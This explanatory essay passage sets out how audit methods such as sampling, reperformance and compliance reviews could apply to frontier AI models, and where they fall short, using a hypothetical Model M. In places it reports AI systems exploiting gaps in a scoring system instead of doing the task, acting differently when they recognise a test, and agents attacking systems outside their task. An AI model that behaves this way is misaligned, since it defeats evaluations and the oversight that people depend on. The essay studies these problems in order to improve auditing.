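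To reperform the decision, the auditor applies the policy herself, using only the papers the approvers had. Those papers report three successes in twenty and omit the other runs, so she makes the same decision. She finds that the approvers followed the policy but had incomplete information.

### Where the methods fit badly

So far the auditor has accepted the company's own test. SOC 2 auditors can consult published criteria, but there is no agreement on how demanding a hacking test must be for a low score to be meaningful. Gomez and colleagues propose that an auditor confirm that evaluators used "rigorous elicitation techniques". Two auditors comparing hashes will get the same answer, but they may disagree about whether ten hours per network was rigorous. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define their own measures and criteria instead of accepting the company's. That would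 help if the threshold of six networks were too high. But until auditors agree on a standard, one may pass a model that another would fail.

Sampling also requires a complete list of items to sample from. The payroll auditor could list every software release, and an AI auditor can list every test run from the computing records. But nobody can list every way an attacker might use Model M, or every network the model might attack. The developer chose the twenty practice networks, so the model's 15% success rate applies only to those networks and is not an estimate for real companies.

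Published rates have the same limitation. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* relays a TechCrunch report on results from the testing company Gray Swan, which measured how often models exploit gaps in a scoring system instead of doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Such a large gap is useful for comparing the models, but another 25 scenarios could give quite different percentages, and neither figure measures how often a model cheats in ordinary use.

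A failed attack is also weak evidence if the tester was unskilled or gave up early. If Model M has a 1% chance of breaking into a certain network on each attempt, it will almost certainly fail a test that allows one attempt. But an attacker may be willing to make 100 attempts, and if they are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Repeating the test with the same instructions would not reveal this, because the second tester would probably fail too. Differences in time or skill may also explain why Irregular got weaker results from Astra than OpenAI's own experts did.

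A software ticket from March stays the same when an auditor opens it in July, but a model may behave differently if it recognises a test, as Astra often did. Transcripts of real work reduce this problem, but few exist before a release, and probably none come from attackers.

Finally, the system may change during the audit. According to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring system as it existed up to 21 July, although OpenAI was expanding it during their review. If a control changes once, a SOC 2 auditor can test it before and after the change. But if the developer updates Model M weekly, a six-month period includes 26 versions, and a sample of 60 transcripts contains only two or three from each. By the payroll formula, two clean transcripts from one version are consistent with faults in up to 78% of its transcripts. The auditor can pool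 the versions only if she has good reason to think they behave alike.

### Searching for rare misconduct

A sample of 60 is often enough to test approvals because an auditor can tolerate a failure rate of a few per cent. Serious misconduct by a model can be far rarer and still matter. If agents attack a system outside their task in one transcript in 10,000, a company whose agents complete a million tasks a day has about 100 such attacks daily.

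The chance that a random sample of n transcripts includes at least one of these cases is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n.

With a sample of 60 transcripts, the auditor has about a 0.6% chance of seeing anything wrong. For a 95% chance, she would need to read about 30,000. At ten minutes each, that would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years.

Finding one case in 30,000 would still give her only a rough idea of the true rate, because the 95% confidence interval would run from about one in 1.2 million to about one in 5,400.

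Sample sizes that work for common faults are too small to measure a rate of one in 10,000. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) recommends about 200 transcripts for estimating how often a violation occurs in a set of test tasks. With accurate graders, the margin of error is under five percentage points if the true rate is 10% or less, but five percentage points is 500 times one in 10,000.

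The auditor can find rare cases sooner by looking where they are most likely to be, as OpenAI did when it searched for transcripts that mentioned Hugging Face's internal systems. *Hodoscope* (2026), a study of methods for finding misbehaviour by AI agents, measures how much of a log a reviewer has to inspect before reaching the first confirmed case. This is a sensible way to compare search methods, but it does not give the rate of misbehaviour. A reviewer who finds a case after inspecting 1% of a log cannot tell whether the other 99% contains none or thousands. She also cannot assume that the rate in a suspicious part of the log applies to the rest.

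Automated screening covers every transcript, but the scanner makes mistakes. If ten of 100,000 transcripts show serious misconduct, a scanner that catches 90% of such cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag nine real cases and about 1,000 harmless ones. It would therefore flag about 1% of all transcripts, which is 100 times the true rate of misconduct.

If people read everything the scanner flagged, they can discard the false alarms and keep the nine real cases. To estimate the total, they also need to know how many cases the scanner missed.

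The auditor can put an upper limit on that number by reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts. If she reads 3,000 and finds no misconduct, up to 0.1% of the unflagged transcripts, or about 99, could still show it. She could then report nine confirmed cases and an upper limit of about 108 in total, or roughly one transcript in 930. She could defend that statement, though the limit is about ten times the true number.

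*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses a different method, importance sampling. Researchers collect answers from a version of the model altered to fail more often, then correct for the alteration. If a harmful answer is 100 times as likely from the altered version as from the original, it counts as one-hundredth of a case. The method needs far fewer samples, but its estimate can be badly wrong if the altered version rarely produces some of the original's failures. An auditor would also need to know how likely each version was to give each answer, and her estimate would apply only to the prompts she had chosen.

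### Two conclusions an auditor could sign

The auditor could sign an opinion that the company followed its procedure, meaning that it tested Model M, compared the score with the threshold in its policy and obtained both approvals. She could instead sign an opinion that the model is safe, at least with regard to hacking. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between a compliance review, in which an outsider checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, and an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework, as the company applies it, is enough to control the risk.

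A company can follow its policy and procedure perfectly and still release a dangerous model. Even if the auditor recovers the three lost transcripts, they all show failures and the score stands, the practice networks may be harder to attack than most real ones. A model that failed on seventeen of them could then still break into thousands of small businesses. Attackers may also write better prompts than the evaluation team did, or the model may be dangerous in biology, which the claim does not mention. OpenAI's GPT-4o update is a milder real example, since the company ran its usual checks, which included no test for flattery.

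A company can also break its rules without releasing a dangerous model. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish promised risk assessments, including one on loss of control. If the accusation is correct, OpenAI broke a commitment and perhaps the law, but the missing assessments do not show that its models were dangerous. Outsiders can check such an accusation because the promise is public and they can look for the documents.

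For Model M, the auditor could sign only a qualified opinion on procedure, because the company released a version it had not tested and she could not account for three runs. She could not sign the safety opinion at all.

### Three proposed adaptations

Homewood and colleagues propose voluntary compliance reviews. The reviewer, or the company beforehand, can translate each broad commitment into controls that the reviewer marks yes or no. In their example, the company aims to keep its safety case accurate after a model's release. The controls include a quarterly review of possible threats and a meeting about the safety case after each release. These controls are easy to check, but staff could hold every meeting and still miss a fact that makes the safety case wrong.

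In the cheapest version they describe, a large accounting firm reads public statements, organisation charts and board minutes. That firm would not have found Model M's missing runs. In their most thorough version, the accountants work with technical specialists and also examine test results, system logs and how staff work day to day.

Gomez and colleagues propose that companies set up an internal audit function, a team that reports to the board and is separate from the staff it examines. In principle, the team can see everything, and the company does not have to send its most sensitive files outside. Their sample plan allows 100 days to audit a company's tests of hacking ability. Outsiders may not trust people who assess their own employer, so Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists.

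*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, by Carnegie Mellon University researchers Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), presents a framework for a wider range of AI systems. It combines a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions, a grading scale and a report template. Assessors grade both how staff built a system and the results, from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading". They can also give an overall grade of inadequate access, so that a lack of evidence doesn't look like a pass.

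The researchers tried the framework on a tool for labelling business documents, which the company had already withdrawn, and on a tool for allocating housing assistance, which a public agency was still testing. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second. They learned, for example, that the document tool's developers had not consulted its users enough, and that one participant thought nobody had asked for the tool. But they did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so the pilots hardly tested the half of the framework that grades results.

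Six experts also reviewed the framework and were mostly positive, though one thought it less applicable to general-purpose AI, which includes models like M. Another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to such an assessment. One sponsor was PwC, an accounting firm that could sell this kind of work.

| | Homewood and colleagues | Gomez and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
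|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | An outside firm or several firms | An internal team, outside specialists or both | Outside assessors |
| What they examine | Whether the company follows its own framework | Models, the systems around them and decision-making | How staff built a system and how well it works |
| Form of the result | Compliance with each commitment or control | Findings with a risk rating, an owner and a deadline | A grade for each item and an overall grade |
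| Tests reported in the paper | None | None | Two pilots and six expert interviews |
| Main weakness for Model M | The company's commitments may be weak or vague | Outsiders may doubt the team's independence | The pilots did not include a general-purpose model |

### Whether to begin with procedure

Starting with procedural audits is practical because auditors already know how to examine approvals, access rights and version records, and they don't have to wait for scientists to agree on a hacking test. Homewood and colleagues also cite research suggesting that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. Auditors who later judge safety will need the same transcripts and decision records.

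Critics can reply that the public will read "audited" as "safe". A developer could advertise a clean report on a weak policy, and auditors are more likely to find exceptions at a company with strict promises than at one with vague promises. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's policy at the time, which said the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions. No auditor could find a breach of that sentence. They suggest that reviewers list the commitments too vague to test, which would at least show how little a company had promised.

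Companies may also buy the least informative kind of audit. Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as the cheapest and least disruptive, with findings that stay current longest, but warn that they can fail to reflect technical reality. An audit that only confirms that documents exist would have missed the problems at both Equifax and Boeing. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling policies, yet it left known security flaws unrepaired and attackers exploited them. At Boeing, auditors found that staff systematically failed to follow written procedures for the 737 MAX.

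Auditors can still reasonably start with procedure if they test what staff did, as a Type 2 examination requires. Model M's auditor found an untested version and three missing runs without deciding what a perfect hacking test would be, and both findings are relevant to how dangerous the model is. The first page of her opinion should state that the company set the threshold of six networks and that she did not assess whether it was low enough, so that no one is misled.
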